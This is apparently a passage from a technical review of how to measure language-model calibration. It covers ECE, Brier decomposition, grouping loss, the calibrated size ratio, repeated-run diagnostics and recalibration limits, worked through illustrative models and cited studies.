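| Agreement | 0.0680 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Lower is better in every column except resolution. Verbalized confidence has the best ECE and the worst Brier score, and agreement has the reverse. The Brier score equals reliability − resolution + uncertainty, and uncertainty is the same for all three signals (0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.202). Compared with agreement, verbalized confidence gains 0.006 on reliability and loses 0.032 on resolution. The loss is five times the gain. ECE measures the same kind of error as reliability, so it registers the gain and misses the loss. (The rows don't add up exactly, because confidences vary slightly within each bin.)

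Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low ECE of verbalized confidence to scores clustering near the base rate, the overall share of right answers. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, these scores never went above 0.5. That is probably due more to recalibration than to the models stating low confidence, since Ghosh and colleagues describe the scores as calibrated, apparently separately for each combination. When the same models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, it was 90 or higher in about 87% of responses across the whole study.

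Recalibrating each task separately may even overstate the resolution of verbalized confidence. If a model is accurate on one task and poor on another, recalibration moves its confidences on each task toward that task's base rate of correct answers. When the tasks are pooled, the confidences then appear somewhat able to separate right answers from wrong ones, but this separation comes from differences between the tasks.

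### High accuracy keeps ECE small

If a model gives every answer a confidence of 1, its ECE equals its error rate. Such a model with 97% accuracy has an ECE of 0.03, which looks like good calibration, but its confidence can't help identify its mistakes because it is just as certain of them as of its correct answers. If it stays this confident on harder questions and gets only 70% right, its ECE is 0.30. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* that uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. When two models are both uniformly confident in this way, the difference in their ECE mostly reflects their difference in accuracy.

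Even when two models have the same ECE, near-certainty on every answer may explain only one of the figures. Voss reports these results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the table questions:

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.762 | 0.995 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.522 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.655 | 0.889 | 0.235 | 0.182 | 0.812 |

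GPT-4o's ECE and Brier score are identical, which is what near-total certainty would produce. At a confidence of exactly 1, each right answer adds 0 to the sum of squared differences and each wrong answer adds 1, so the Brier score equals the error rate, as does the ECE. A mixture of confidences could also make the two scores match by coincidence, but GPT-4o's mean confidence of 0.995 makes that unlikely. At most 5% of its answers can have had a confidence below 0.9, because a larger share would have pulled the mean below 0.995.

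Gemini's Brier score is well below its ECE because its confidence was often lower when it was wrong. If it had stated 0.889 for every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.234² + 0.655 × 0.345, or about 0.28, instead of 0.182. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 0.236, almost exactly its actual score, so varying its confidence barely improved its score. Voss gives GPT-4o's sample as 2,000 questions in one place and 500 in another, but the difference in AUROC is too large for the discrepancy to matter.

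GPT-4o was more accurate than Gemini, but for someone with time to check a fifth of the answers, using GPT-4o's confidence to choose which ones would work about as well as choosing at random. Gemini's confidence would help much more.

Voss also gave GPT-4o each table in four file formats and used the share of matching answers as the confidence, which raised AUROC to 0.782. Some of GPT-4o's near-certain answers were therefore much more likely to be wrong than others, as in Model B, but its stated confidence barely distinguished them.

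### A gap counts the same at every confidence level

ECE adds up differences between confidence and accuracy without regard to where they occur. Martin-Maroto and colleagues object that a gap of 0.05 is much more serious at a confidence of 0.95 than at 0.55:

- At 0.55, a user expects 45 wrong answers in 100 and gets 50, which is 11% more than expected.
- At 0.95, a user expects 5 wrong answers in 100 and gets 10, which is twice as many.

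They propose the calibrated size ratio, which weights each wrong answer by the inverse of the error rate its confidence implies. The ratio is the sum of 1/(1 − confidence) over the wrong answers, divided by the total number of answers. It should be close to 1 for a calibrated model, and it is 1.11 and 2 in the examples above. A value of 2 means that a calibrated model would need to give twice as many answers to produce these errors by chance.

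A model's error rate can be any number of times the rate its confidence implies while its ECE stays below 1/N, where N is the number of answers. For example, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with a confidence of 0.999999, and one is wrong. Its ECE is just under 0.001. A calibrated model with that confidence would be wrong about once in a million answers, so this model's error rate is about 1,000 times what its confidence implies.

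Whether this is a defect in ECE depends on how people use the answers. In both examples, a user gets 5 more wrong answers per 100 than expected. If each wrong answer takes the same effort to fix, it makes sense to weight the two cases equally, as ECE does. The relative measure is more useful when someone has planned around a low failure rate, for example by deciding that answers with confidence above 0.95 need no human check.

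The ratio is also undefined when a confidence is exactly 1, which language models do output, and one wrong answer with a confidence just below 1 can dominate it. It doesn't distinguish Model A from Model B either. Both have a ratio of 0.2 / 0.15 = 1.33, because it too is calculated only from confidences and outcomes.

### Why a single confident error proves little

A calibrated model gets 5% of its answers wrong at a confidence of 0.95, so 1,000 such answers should include about 50 errors. A model that made none would be underconfident. A collection of confident errors, however striking, is therefore weak evidence that a model is overconfident.

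An excess of wrong answers over the expected number is better evidence. The expected number is the sum of 1 − confidence over all the answers. For GPT-4o on the table questions, that is about 0.5 per 100, but the model got about 24 per 100 wrong, a difference too large for chance to explain.

But the total number of excess mistakes doesn't show where a model is overconfident. At a confidence of 0.85, Models A and B should each make 150 mistakes, but each makes about 200. Model A's extra 50 come from being slightly overconfident on every question. Model B makes 85 more mistakes than expected on the 100 impossible questions and 35 fewer on the other 900.

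### What concentrated overconfidence means

Overconfidence is concentrated when it falls mostly on an identifiable subset of questions. The subset must be identifiable because the wrong answers in any single run always belong to some subset. In one run of Model A, 200 questions account for every error, but these are only the questions it got wrong that time, and the next run will produce a different set.

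One way to define concentrated overconfidence is to run the model repeatedly on the same questions. A question's item accuracy is the share of runs in which the model gets it right, and its overconfidence is the model's mean confidence on that question minus its item accuracy. Overconfidence is concentrated in this sense if a small share of the questions has large positive values that persist in new runs. With enough runs, every question has an overconfidence of about +0.05 for Model A, while for Model B, 100 questions have +0.85 and the rest have −0.04.

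This definition depends on how much the model's answers vary. Hu had the moderation models always choose the most probable verdict, and their error rates barely changed across three random seeds. In a setup like that, item accuracy is 0 or 1 for nearly every question, so any overconfident model will resemble Model B. A confidence of 0.8 can also be reasonable on a question the model always gets wrong. For example, a model may have learned the right answers to 80 of 100 questions that look equally familiar. If it can't distinguish those 80 from the other 20, then 0.8 is the right confidence for all 100, including the ones it will always get wrong.

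The alternative is to look for groups of questions that a researcher can name in advance, such as questions about virology or about people from a certain country. In this sense, overconfidence is concentrated in a group if confidence exceeds accuracy by much more inside the group than outside it. This helps users more, because they can tell which new answers to distrust. It is also a fairer criticism of the model, which could in principle have used the same grouping to lower its confidence.

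The rule must not depend on the correct answer, because a moderator using the model doesn't already know which items are harmful. This rules out Hu's division into harmful and benign items. Dividing items by the correct answer can also make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If half the items are harmful and a model flags every item as harmful with a confidence of 0.5, its overall ECE is 0, but its ECE is 0.5 on both the harmful and the benign items.

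Grouping Llama's decisions by its own verdict gives a much weaker contrast. Based on its error rates, about 52% of the items it flagged were harmful, and about 66% of the items it passed were benign. Grouping by source benchmark is legitimate because a moderator can know where an item came from. OLMo's high ECE on BeaverTails is therefore a better example of concentrated overconfidence than Llama's 0.730 on benign items.

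Researchers can find the groups by searching the data, provided they test them on new data. Chen and colleagues fitted a decision tree to a model's internal representations of questions, and the tree divided the questions into groups with different error rates. They then measured calibration in those groups on questions they had not used to fit the tree. The separate questions are needed because a search through enough possible groups will find one that did badly by chance.

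Voss likewise fitted a recalibration method on half of the table questions and tested it on the other half. Adding features such as table size and question complexity to Platt scaling raised Llama's AUROC from 0.518 to 0.619, but ECE hardly changed, at 0.029 without the features and 0.031 with them. Llama was more likely to be wrong on complex questions and large tables, so some of its overconfidence was concentrated there.

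Groups of this kind usually capture only part of the variation. Suppose a group of 200 questions contains all of Model B's 100 impossible ones. Accuracy is about 44% inside the group and 89% outside it. This difference accounts for 0.032 of the grouping loss of 0.071, and the rest comes from variation within the group of 200. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the part explained by any set of groups is a lower bound on the total. A researcher who finds no concentration may therefore just have chosen the wrong groups.

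The two definitions can also give different results. If a model always gets the same 100 questions wrong and those questions have nothing visible in common, repeated runs will find them but no rule based on visible features will. If the model is right half the time on every question about large tables but states a confidence of 0.95, it is badly overconfident on that group even though it never fails consistently on any one question.

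Hiremath and Hiremath say that Llama's confident errors come mainly from a few categories of trick question, such as counting and set theory, which would mean that the errors cluster by category. But they did not compare individual questions across runs, and their 47 questions are spread over 21 categories. A typical category has only about two questions, so one question that the model always gets wrong is enough to make the whole category appear error-prone.

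## Finding confident mistakes item by item

Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average, so a researcher has to look at individual answers to find which questions caused it. Some checks need only a saved file of each answer's confidence and whether it was right. Running the model again on the same questions takes more compute but shows much more about where the mistakes fall. Information about each question, such as its topic, also helps.

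### Counting confident errors

The easiest check is to draw two histograms of confidence, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. If confidence is useful, it will tend to be lower for the wrong answers. If both histograms peak near 1, confidence is little help in finding mistakes.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents from six AI labs, plots each wrong answer as a dot at the model's stated confidence and prints the number of wrong answers and the total number scored beside the dots. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100 out of 100, which leaves little room to separate right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale. In one condition, though, only one Fable 5 answer had a confidence below 60. That answer was right, but the resulting 100% accuracy is not meaningful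 with a single answer in the band.

Hiremath and Hiremath count the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.90. To judge whether such a count is too high, a researcher compares it with its expected value, the sum of 1 − confidence over all answers above the threshold. If the answers are independent, the count for a calibrated model has this variance:

variance = Σ confidence × (1 − confidence)

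For example, suppose a model gives 200 answers with confidence 0.95, and 30 of them are wrong.

- The expected number of errors is 200 × 0.05 = 10.
- The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 3.1.
- The model made 20 more errors than expected, which is about 6.5 standard deviations. A calibrated model would make 30 or more errors less than once in ten million tries.

With 14 errors instead of 30, the excess would be only 1.3 standard deviations, which is unremarkable.

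This calculation assumes 200 different questions. Repeated runs provide more information about the questions in a set, but they don't add new questions. Suppose the 200 answers came from 20 questions asked ten times each, and the model always gives the same answer to the same question. Thirty errors would mean that it got 3 of the 20 questions wrong. A calibrated model would get 1 wrong on average and 3 or more wrong about 7.5% of the time, so the evidence for overconfidence is weak.

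The count can't show whether the errors are concentrated on particular questions. Model A from the previous section is equally accurate on every question, while Model B always fails the same 100 of its 1,000 questions. Both models' counts exceed the expected number by more than four standard deviations.

### The calibrated size ratio

Written as a formula, the calibrated size ratio of Martin-Maroto and colleagues is:

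ratio = (1 / N) × Σ 1 / (1 − confidence), summed over the wrong answers only

In the example of 200 answers, each of the 30 errors contributes 1 / 0.05 = 20, so the ratio is 30 × 20 / 200 = 3. A calibrated model would need to give about 600 answers at that confidence to make 30 errors. The standard deviation of the ratio for a calibrated model is

√(Σ confidence / (1 − confidence)) / N, summed over all answers

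which is 0.31 here. The ratio is therefore about 6.5 standard deviations above 1, exactly as far as the error count was above its expected value. When every answer has the same confidence, the ratio is just the count divided by its expected value, so it adds something only when confidences vary.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues also prove a lower bound that requires no individual answers:

ratio ≥ (1 − accuracy) / (1 − mean confidence of the wrong answers)

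If a paper reports that 20% of answers were wrong and that their mean confidence was 0.95, the ratio must be at least 0.20 / 0.05 = 4.

Their proof that ECE can stay below 1/N while the ratio is arbitrarily large works for any set of N answers with at least one mistake.

1. Set one wrong answer aside. Assign confidences to the others so that mean confidence equals accuracy in every bin, which makes their contribution to ECE zero. If any of these confidences is exactly 1, lower it by a negligible amount.
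2. Give the wrong answer a confidence of 1 − δ, where δ is a very small number. The other answers in its bin balance exactly, so this one answer adds about (1 − δ)/N to ECE. The total stays below 1/N.
3. The same answer adds 1/(Nδ) to the ratio. As δ shrinks toward zero, this grows without limit.

A ratio near 1 can also hide miscalibration because, unlike in ECE, overconfidence at one confidence level can cancel underconfidence at another. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.95 confidence and gets 10 wrong, twice the expected number, then gives 100 answers at 0.5 and gets none wrong. The ratio is (10 × 20) / 200 = 1, which suggests perfect calibration, but the ECE is 0.275.

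The ratio is also very noisy when confidences are close to 1. Martin-Maroto and colleagues simulated ten kinds of calibrated confidence distribution. For one skewed toward 1, the ratio's standard deviation averaged about 12.6, so a ratio of 10 would be unremarkable. In simulations with 100 answers, the ratio was more than three standard deviations too high in 0.70% of runs, compared with 0.13% under a normal distribution.

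The ratio is undefined for answers with a confidence of exactly 1. Martin-Maroto and colleagues suggest using a value just below 1 instead, but the ratio then depends on which value is chosen. Suppose a model gives 200 answers with confidence 1 and gets one wrong. Replacing 1 with 0.9999 gives a ratio of 50, and replacing it with 0.99999 gives 500. Both are far enough above 1 to indicate overconfidence, but neither is a good measure of how overconfident the model is.

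For stated confidence, counting wrong answers is easier to defend. A researcher can treat a stated 1.0 as 0.99, assuming the model rounded, and check whether more than about 1 in 100 of those answers are wrong.

### Error rate against coverage

A user may plan to accept a model's most confident answers and check the rest. Coverage is the share of answers the user accepts. To plot error rate against coverage, a researcher sorts the answers from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on.

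The 100-answer example used to explain ECE has three levels of confidence and therefore three points on this curve:

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.95 only | 40% | 6 | 15.0% |
| 0.95 and 0.75 | 70% | 15 | 21.4% |
| All | 100% | 27 | 27.0% |

Confident errors show up at the low-coverage end of the risk-coverage curve. If the error rate there is still 15%, a stricter threshold can't reduce it, because those answers already have the model's highest confidence. When many answers tie for the highest confidence, any order among them is arbitrary, so the curve has no meaningful value until coverage includes them all.

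The area under the curve (AURC) is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. If confidence is uninformative, the curve is flat and AURC equals the overall error rate. Hu reports AURC for the content moderation models. OLMo-2-7B had a lower ECE than Google's Gemma-2-9B (0.127 against 0.168) but a much higher AURC (0.246 against 0.082). Part of the difference in AURC comes from accuracy, since OLMo got 32% of the items wrong and Gemma 17%. But Gemma's AURC is also less than half its error rate, while OLMo's is about three-quarters, so Gemma's confidence better distinguishes its mistakes from its correct answers.

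The curve depends only on the order of the confidences. A model that states 0.99 for answers that are correct 80% of the time and 0.98 for answers that are correct 60% of the time has a useful curve, although both confidences are far too high. Models A and B give every answer the same confidence, so their curve is a flat line at 20%.

Small samples make the error rate least reliable at low coverage. At 5% coverage of 200 questions, the error rate comes from ten answers, so one mistake changes it by 10 percentage points. Meyer and colleagues call their curves only descriptive because each of their two models made fewer than ten errors.

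### Running the same questions again

Repeated runs can distinguish Model A from Model B, and two are enough to start. Model A has a 0.8 chance of getting each question right, so it should get 0.8 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 640 questions right both times. Model B never gets its 100 impossible questions right, but it has a 0.889² chance of getting each of the other 900 right both times, so it should get about 711 right both times. After accounting for the number right in each run, chance moves this comparison by only about 5 questions, so it can't plausibly explain a difference of 71.

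The calculation also gives the variance of item accuracy:

variance of item accuracy = share right in both runs − (accuracy)²

For Model B this is 0.711 − 0.640 = 0.071, which equals its grouping loss because all its answers have the same confidence. For Model A it is zero.

Ten runs make the difference visible question by question. The table gives the expected number of questions at each score.

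| Runs right out of 10 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1–5 | 33 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 289 | 79 |
| 8–10 | 678 | 818 |

Both models average 8 correct answers in 10 runs of each question, but the variance of that count across questions is 1.6 for Model A and about 8.0 for Model B. If every question had the same accuracy p, the variance over R runs would be R × p × (1 − p), or 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6. Model B's accuracy varies between questions with a variance of 0.071, which adds R × (R − 1) × 0.071, or about 6.4, to the variance of its count.

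A score of 0 out of 10 doesn't prove that a model can never answer the question. A model with a true accuracy of 0.26 on that question would still score 0 about one time in twenty, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. With 30 runs, a model would have the same chance of scoring 0 if its true accuracy were about 0.10. Ten runs can therefore identify questions that a model usually gets wrong, but they can't distinguish questions it always gets wrong from those it occasionally gets right.

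No question is especially hard for Model A, but in any set of runs it will do badly on some by chance. Suppose a researcher runs each model five times and picks the 100 questions with the lowest scores. Model A will have answered those questions correctly only about 47% of the time, so at a confidence of 0.85 it will appear overconfident by 0.38 on them. Reporting this figure would be a mistake, because the researcher chose the questions for their low scores.

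The remedy is to choose the questions using half the runs and measure overconfidence on the other half. In five new runs, Model A's accuracy on its chosen questions returns to about 80%, and its apparent overconfidence falls to 0.05. Model B still gets all 100 of its chosen questions wrong, so its overconfidence stays at 0.85.

Repeated runs are informative only if the answers can vary, so researchers should sample tokens at random or reword the question. They should also ask for confidence in every run, since it can change too. Meyer and colleagues asked two models to rate the same answers using equivalent prompts, and the average rating changed by 0.043 to 0.084, depending on the prompt and model.

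Saving the answers themselves also helps, because a model that scores 0 out of 10 on a question may have given ten different wrong answers or the same wrong answer ten times. In the first case the model is guessing, and a user without an answer key could notice the disagreement. In the second case there is no disagreement to notice.

Meyer and colleagues found some answers of the second kind on trivia questions. When they sampled three more answers to each question, all three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. One mistake named the wrong boxer, and another gave the wrong origin for a historical ambulance. These samples are too small to estimate how common such mistakes are. Three repetitions also don't show that a model would always make the same mistake, since a wrong answer with a 70% chance of appearing would appear three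 times in a row about a third of the time.

Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, looked for this stability inside models by measuring how much their internal activations moved when the input changed slightly. Overconfident errors were not clearly more sensitive to these changes than confident correct answers. Testing for this kind of instability may therefore miss confident mistakes, so researchers still need to check whether the answers are correct.

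*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses repetition to expose failures that average accuracy hides. Its benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in total, that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try and 100% with repeated tries. When they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants, their average score fell to 85.8%.

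Independent failures also add up, so a fall like this doesn't by itself show that failures are concentrated. Model A would get all four runs right on 41% of its questions, while Model B, with the same average accuracy, would do so on 56% because its failures fall on fewer questions. The more direct evidence of concentration in the benchmark is that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning also helped much less on those questions than on text questions.

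Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This makes the benchmark good for finding failures but unsuitable for estimating how often models fail at simple tasks in general. It also measures only correctness. To find confident mistakes, a researcher would need to record the model's confidence in each answer and compare it with whether that answer was correct.

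### Measuring error by group

Repeated runs can find the questions a model gets wrong. But to know which new questions the model is likely to get wrong, a user needs groups of questions that can be recognized without knowing the correct answers. Hu's split into harmful and benign items can't be used for this because it depends on those answers.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim et al., 2017) illustrates the problem with a weather forecast. A forecaster gives each of ten days a 0.8 chance of rain in one city and a 0.2 chance in another. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The mayor of the first city could still complain that its sunny days were given a 0.8 chance of rain, while the other city's sunny days were given only 0.2. The complaint is unreasonable because nobody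 could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

Multicalibration is a standard that requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. Among questions in a group that receive the same predicted probability, the prediction may differ from the average true probability by at most a small tolerance α, apart from a small allowance for rarely used values. Groups can overlap, so one question could belong to "history", "asks for a date" and "more than 50 words". A rule must assign each question to its groups using only the question itself.

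The groups must also be large enough. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues first derive a simple upper bound on the number of examples needed to learn a multicalibrated predictor, which they then improve. It grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α⁶ × γ⁶)

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Checking more groups costs little, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of their number. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the bound by 64. The exact power matters less than the general lesson that small groups are far more expensive than many groups.

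If a model's true accuracy is 0.85, its measured accuracy on 50 questions has a standard deviation of 0.05. A group of that size can reveal overconfidence of 0.10 but not much less. Because noise inflates ECE in small groups, Hu treats the pooled figure as primary. The signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy suits small groups better than ECE does. If a researcher tests 20 independent groups at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

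*Zuse* (2026), which describes a family of models for European languages, compares group differences with the expected noise. The pooled calibration error of the largest model, Zuse-27B, was low, but the average error within its 11 data sources was 0.035, more than twice the pooled figure, because overconfidence on some sources offset underconfidence on others. When items were grouped by language, errors reached 0.067, but the languages had different mixtures of tasks. On items that allowed a closer comparison, the gap between confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.015 across languages, and sampling noise alone would give about 0.014. That leaves a standard deviation of only about 0.005 for real differences between languages. The miscalibration depended on the task, so grouping only by language would have been misleading.

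Grouping questions by difficulty is also useful when a researcher can set the difficulty in advance. Michael and colleagues used LifeEval, a question set with four levels of difficulty based on how close an answer must be to count as right. Models became more overconfident as the required precision increased. On two easier sets, a science quiz and the English part of the SAT, the models were underconfident. Models could therefore look well calibrated on a mixture of easy and hard questions.

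Showing that mistakes are concentrated in one category requires counting the right answers in each category as well as the wrong ones. Voss sorted Llama-3.3-70B's roughly 630 wrong answers about tables by type, and 298 of them, or 47%, were aggregation errors. This is evidence of concentration only if aggregation questions made up much less than 47% of the test.

**Estimating the grouping loss.** When the data has no obvious groups, Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a program to find groups, then calculate a lower bound on the grouping loss.

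1. Divide the answers into two halves with similar confidences.
2. In the first half, sort the answers into 15 bins by confidence. In each bin, fit a decision tree that splits the answers into regions with different accuracies. For neural networks, the splits use the network's internal representation of each input.
3. In the second half, measure the accuracy of each region and calculate how much it varies within a bin.
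4. Subtract the variation that sampling noise would produce, and the part that comes from putting slightly different confidences in the same bin.

The fourth step matters a great deal. Suppose all answers have the same confidence and the groups have nothing to do with accuracy. Sampling noise alone then produces an average apparent grouping loss of

accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × (number of groups − 1) / number of answers

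With 1,000 answers in 100 groups and an accuracy of 0.80, chance alone adds 0.016 to the estimated grouping loss. With 47 answers in 21 categories, as in Hiremath and Hiremath, it adds 0.068 at the same accuracy. Model B's real grouping loss is 0.071, so a small test with many categories could make Model A look almost as bad. The correction needs at least two answers in every region. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest about a dozen on average and used 30 in their own experiments.

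Image classifiers trained on photographs showed substantial grouping loss when tested on paintings, tattoos and embroidery, but little or none on ordinary photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another, even after recalibration had made it look well calibrated overall. A text classifier also showed grouping loss on five topics that were absent from its training, with no evidence of it on five familiar ones. This suggests that a model may need a new check when it is used on unfamiliar material, although none of these classifiers was a modern reasoning model.

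### Why rescaling confidence can't repair Model B

The usual remedy for overconfidence is to adjust the confidences after the model produces them. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Both methods take only the original confidence as input, so two answers with the same original confidence always get the same adjusted one.

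At best, such a method lowers every one of Model B's confidences from 0.85 to 0.80, which brings ECE to 0 but improves the Brier score only from 0.1625 to 0.1600. A method that could recognize the 100 impossible questions and give them a confidence of 0, while giving the others 0.889, would lower the Brier score to 0.0889.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove this limit in general:

new grouping loss = old grouping loss + variance of accuracy among old confidence levels that now share one value

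The last term can't be negative, so recalibration never lowers the grouping loss, and merging confidence levels that differed in accuracy raises it. Suppose half of a model's answers had confidence 0.9 and were 85% accurate, and the other half had confidence 0.7 and were 75% accurate. Changing every confidence to 0.8 makes ECE zero but adds 0.0025 to the grouping loss, because the two sets now have the same confidence despite their different accuracies.

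Hu's results agree with this. Fitting one temperature for each model cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the order of the confidences, so the adjusted confidences were no more useful for choosing which items a person should review. *Zuse* found that a single temperature lowered calibration error on only 7 of its 11 data sources. The best temperature for each source ranged from about 0.25, which makes confidences more extreme, to 2.5, which makes them less extreme.

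Recalibration can create confident errors. When Martin-Maroto and colleagues applied isotonic regression to a standard classifier on 15 datasets, the average calibrated size ratio rose from 1.12 to more than 300,000. Isotonic regression assigns a confidence of 1 to the top of the confidence range if every example there is right in the data used for fitting, and the first mistake there in new data then raises the ratio enormously. A few datasets dominate the average, so it overstates the typical case, but the ratio was more than three standard deviations too high on 10 of the 15 datasets, compared with 2 before recalibration. With Platt scaling, the number was 0.

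To repair Model B, a method needs information besides the model's confidence. Multicalibration uses group membership. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues repeatedly adjusts the predictions in groups where they are off, and they prove that this can be done without increasing the overall squared error. It would help with Model B only if the impossible questions shared a recognizable feature. Otherwise, a user would have to check answers against another source.

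### What an evaluation should report

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports how often a program could read a confidence from the model's reply, and sets a minimum rate of 80% for including a result in its ECE comparison. This matters because a model may fail to give a usable number mainly on questions where it is unsure, in which case the remaining answers would give a misleading picture. Along with that rate, an evaluation should report:

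- the number of different questions, the number of runs of each, and how the runs could differ
- accuracy, mean confidence and the signed gap between them, with an interval that treats the question, not the run, as the unit
- histograms of confidence for right and wrong answers, and the number of errors above a threshold chosen in advance, next to the expected number
- the error rate at several levels of coverage, such as 50%, 80% and 100%
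- the number of questions at each score from 0 to R right out of R runs, with any list of worst questions tested on separate runs
- the signed gap and the number of questions in each group named in advance
- a file with every question, answer, confidence and mark, as Hu provides, so that others can test different groups without running the models again

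## Why calibration error can fall and rise as reasoning gets longer

Suppose a model gives the same confidence to every answer at a certain reasoning budget. All the answers then fall into one bin, and expected calibration error (ECE) is the absolute difference between that confidence and the model's accuracy. Longer reasoning can change both numbers, so ECE can rise or fall.

### Three ways for ECE to change direction

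These invented cases list accuracy, confidence and ECE at successive budgets, from shortest to longest.

| Case | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early gains | 0.50, 0.70, 0.72, 0.72 | 0.70, 0.78, 0.88, 0.95 | 0.20, 0.08, 0.16, 0.23 |
| Late gains | 0.50, 0.55, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 |
| No gains | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.15, 0.00, 0.20 |

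When accuracy improves early, ECE falls at first because a little reasoning fixes many mistakes. It rises again once accuracy stalls and confidence keeps growing, which makes the curve U-shaped. When accuracy improves late, confidence jumps first, so ECE peaks in the middle. When accuracy doesn't improve, the curve is also U-shaped, but only because the model goes from underconfident to overconfident.

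While a model is overconfident,

change in ECE = change in confidence − change in accuracy

and while it is underconfident, the signs are reversed. ECE therefore changes direction when accuracy stops rising faster than confidence, or the reverse. It also changes direction when the model crosses from underconfidence to overconfidence while confidence keeps rising faster. (If both happen at the same budget, they cancel and ECE keeps going the same way.)

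A researcher who tests only a few budgets can easily miss a crossing. In the no-gains case, testing only the shortest and longest budgets would show ECE rising from 0.15 to 0.20, but not that calibration was perfect at a budget in between.

If a model is nearly certain of every answer at every reasoning budget, its ECE is close to its error rate, so its ECE changes direction only where its accuracy does.

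If confidence varies between answers, ECE equals the overconfidence gap plus 2U, where U is the contribution of the underconfident bins. ECE can therefore fall and then rise because of U alone, even if the gap stays constant. For example, if the gap stays at 0.10 over three budgets while U goes from 0.05 to 0 and back to 0.05, ECE goes from 0.20 to 0.10 and back to 0.20. This effect is small for very confident models, since at a mean confidence of 0.98, U can add at most 0.04 to ECE.

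### The Hypothesis Lock-In Model

Hiremath and Hiremath offer a theory of why confidence might outrun accuracy, which they call the Hypothesis Lock-In Model. It describes reasoning in three steps:

1. The language model draws an initial hypothesis about the answer.
2. It writes its reasoning token by token. Each token depends on the question, the hypothesis and the text so far, so tokens that support the hypothesis are more likely than tokens that contradict it.
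3. It gives an answer and a confidence based on everything it has written.

The first few tokens of a real language model's reasoning can play the role of a hypothesis, even though the model doesn't draw one as a separate step. One of their trick questions is about a frog that climbs 3 metres up a 10-metre wall each day and slides back 2 metres each night. If the model starts by writing that the frog gains 1 metre a day, the natural continuation is 10 days. The right answer is 8, because the frog reaches the top on the eighth day before it can slide back.

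The theory measures consistency as the share of reasoning tokens so far that support the hypothesis, and assumes that higher consistency never lowers confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath add that training on human ratings may strengthen the effect, because raters tend to prefer confident, coherent answers.

The paper defines Calibration Drift Under Reasoning as a U-shaped relationship between ECE and budget, in which ECE falls at every budget below a critical value B* and rises at every budget above it. This definition is stricter than non-monotonicity. The late-gains case changes direction but doesn't meet the definition, and neither does the path reported for Llama, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's discussion also describes B* as the budget where calibration is worst, although ECE is lowest there by the paper's own definition.

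They state three propositions about the theory:

- **Confidence inflation:** longer reasoning raises confidence even when the chance of being right stays the same.
- **Error amplification:** if some initial hypotheses are wrong, the expected overconfidence gap never shrinks as the budget grows beyond B*.
- **Accuracy plateau:** over some range of budgets above B*, accuracy is roughly constant while confidence keeps rising.

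### Problems with the propositions

In Hiremath and Hiremath's proof of confidence inflation, whether an answer is right depends only on the initial hypothesis. If 40% of the initial hypotheses are wrong, accuracy is 0.60 at every budget. Mean confidence never falls as the budget grows, so the overconfidence gap never falls, and ECE can decrease only if some underconfidence disappears. But they attribute the falling half of the U-shaped ECE curve to reasoning that corrects surface errors, which their proof can't account for because reasoning never corrects an error in it.

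The theory can still produce a U-shaped ECE curve for a model that is overconfident on average. Suppose confidence in the right answers rises from 0.70 to 1 and stays there, while confidence in the wrong answers rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and then to 0.90. If 60% of the answers are right, ECE falls from 0.38 to 0.22 and then rises to 0.36. This requires confidence to grow first on the right answers, but the theory doesn't imply that right hypotheses gain confidence sooner than wrong ones.

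If accuracy stays fixed while confidence rises, error amplification follows at every budget, so it does not depend on B*. It also concerns the signed gap, which is confidence minus accuracy. When a model is underconfident, this gap is negative, so a rise toward zero means better calibration.

The argument for the accuracy plateau uses a different assumption, that corrections are possible but become rarer as more of the text supports the hypothesis. This can explain the missing half of the U. In the early-gains case, the second budget corrects 40% of the original mistakes, the third corrects about 7% of those that remain, and the fourth corrects none. However, the shape depends on how quickly corrections become rarer compared with how quickly confidence grows, and the theory specifies neither rate. If most corrections come late, perhaps because only the longest reasoning includes checking,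 the result is the peak in the late-gains case. Hiremath and Hiremath concede that real models can revise their hypotheses, especially when they reason at length.

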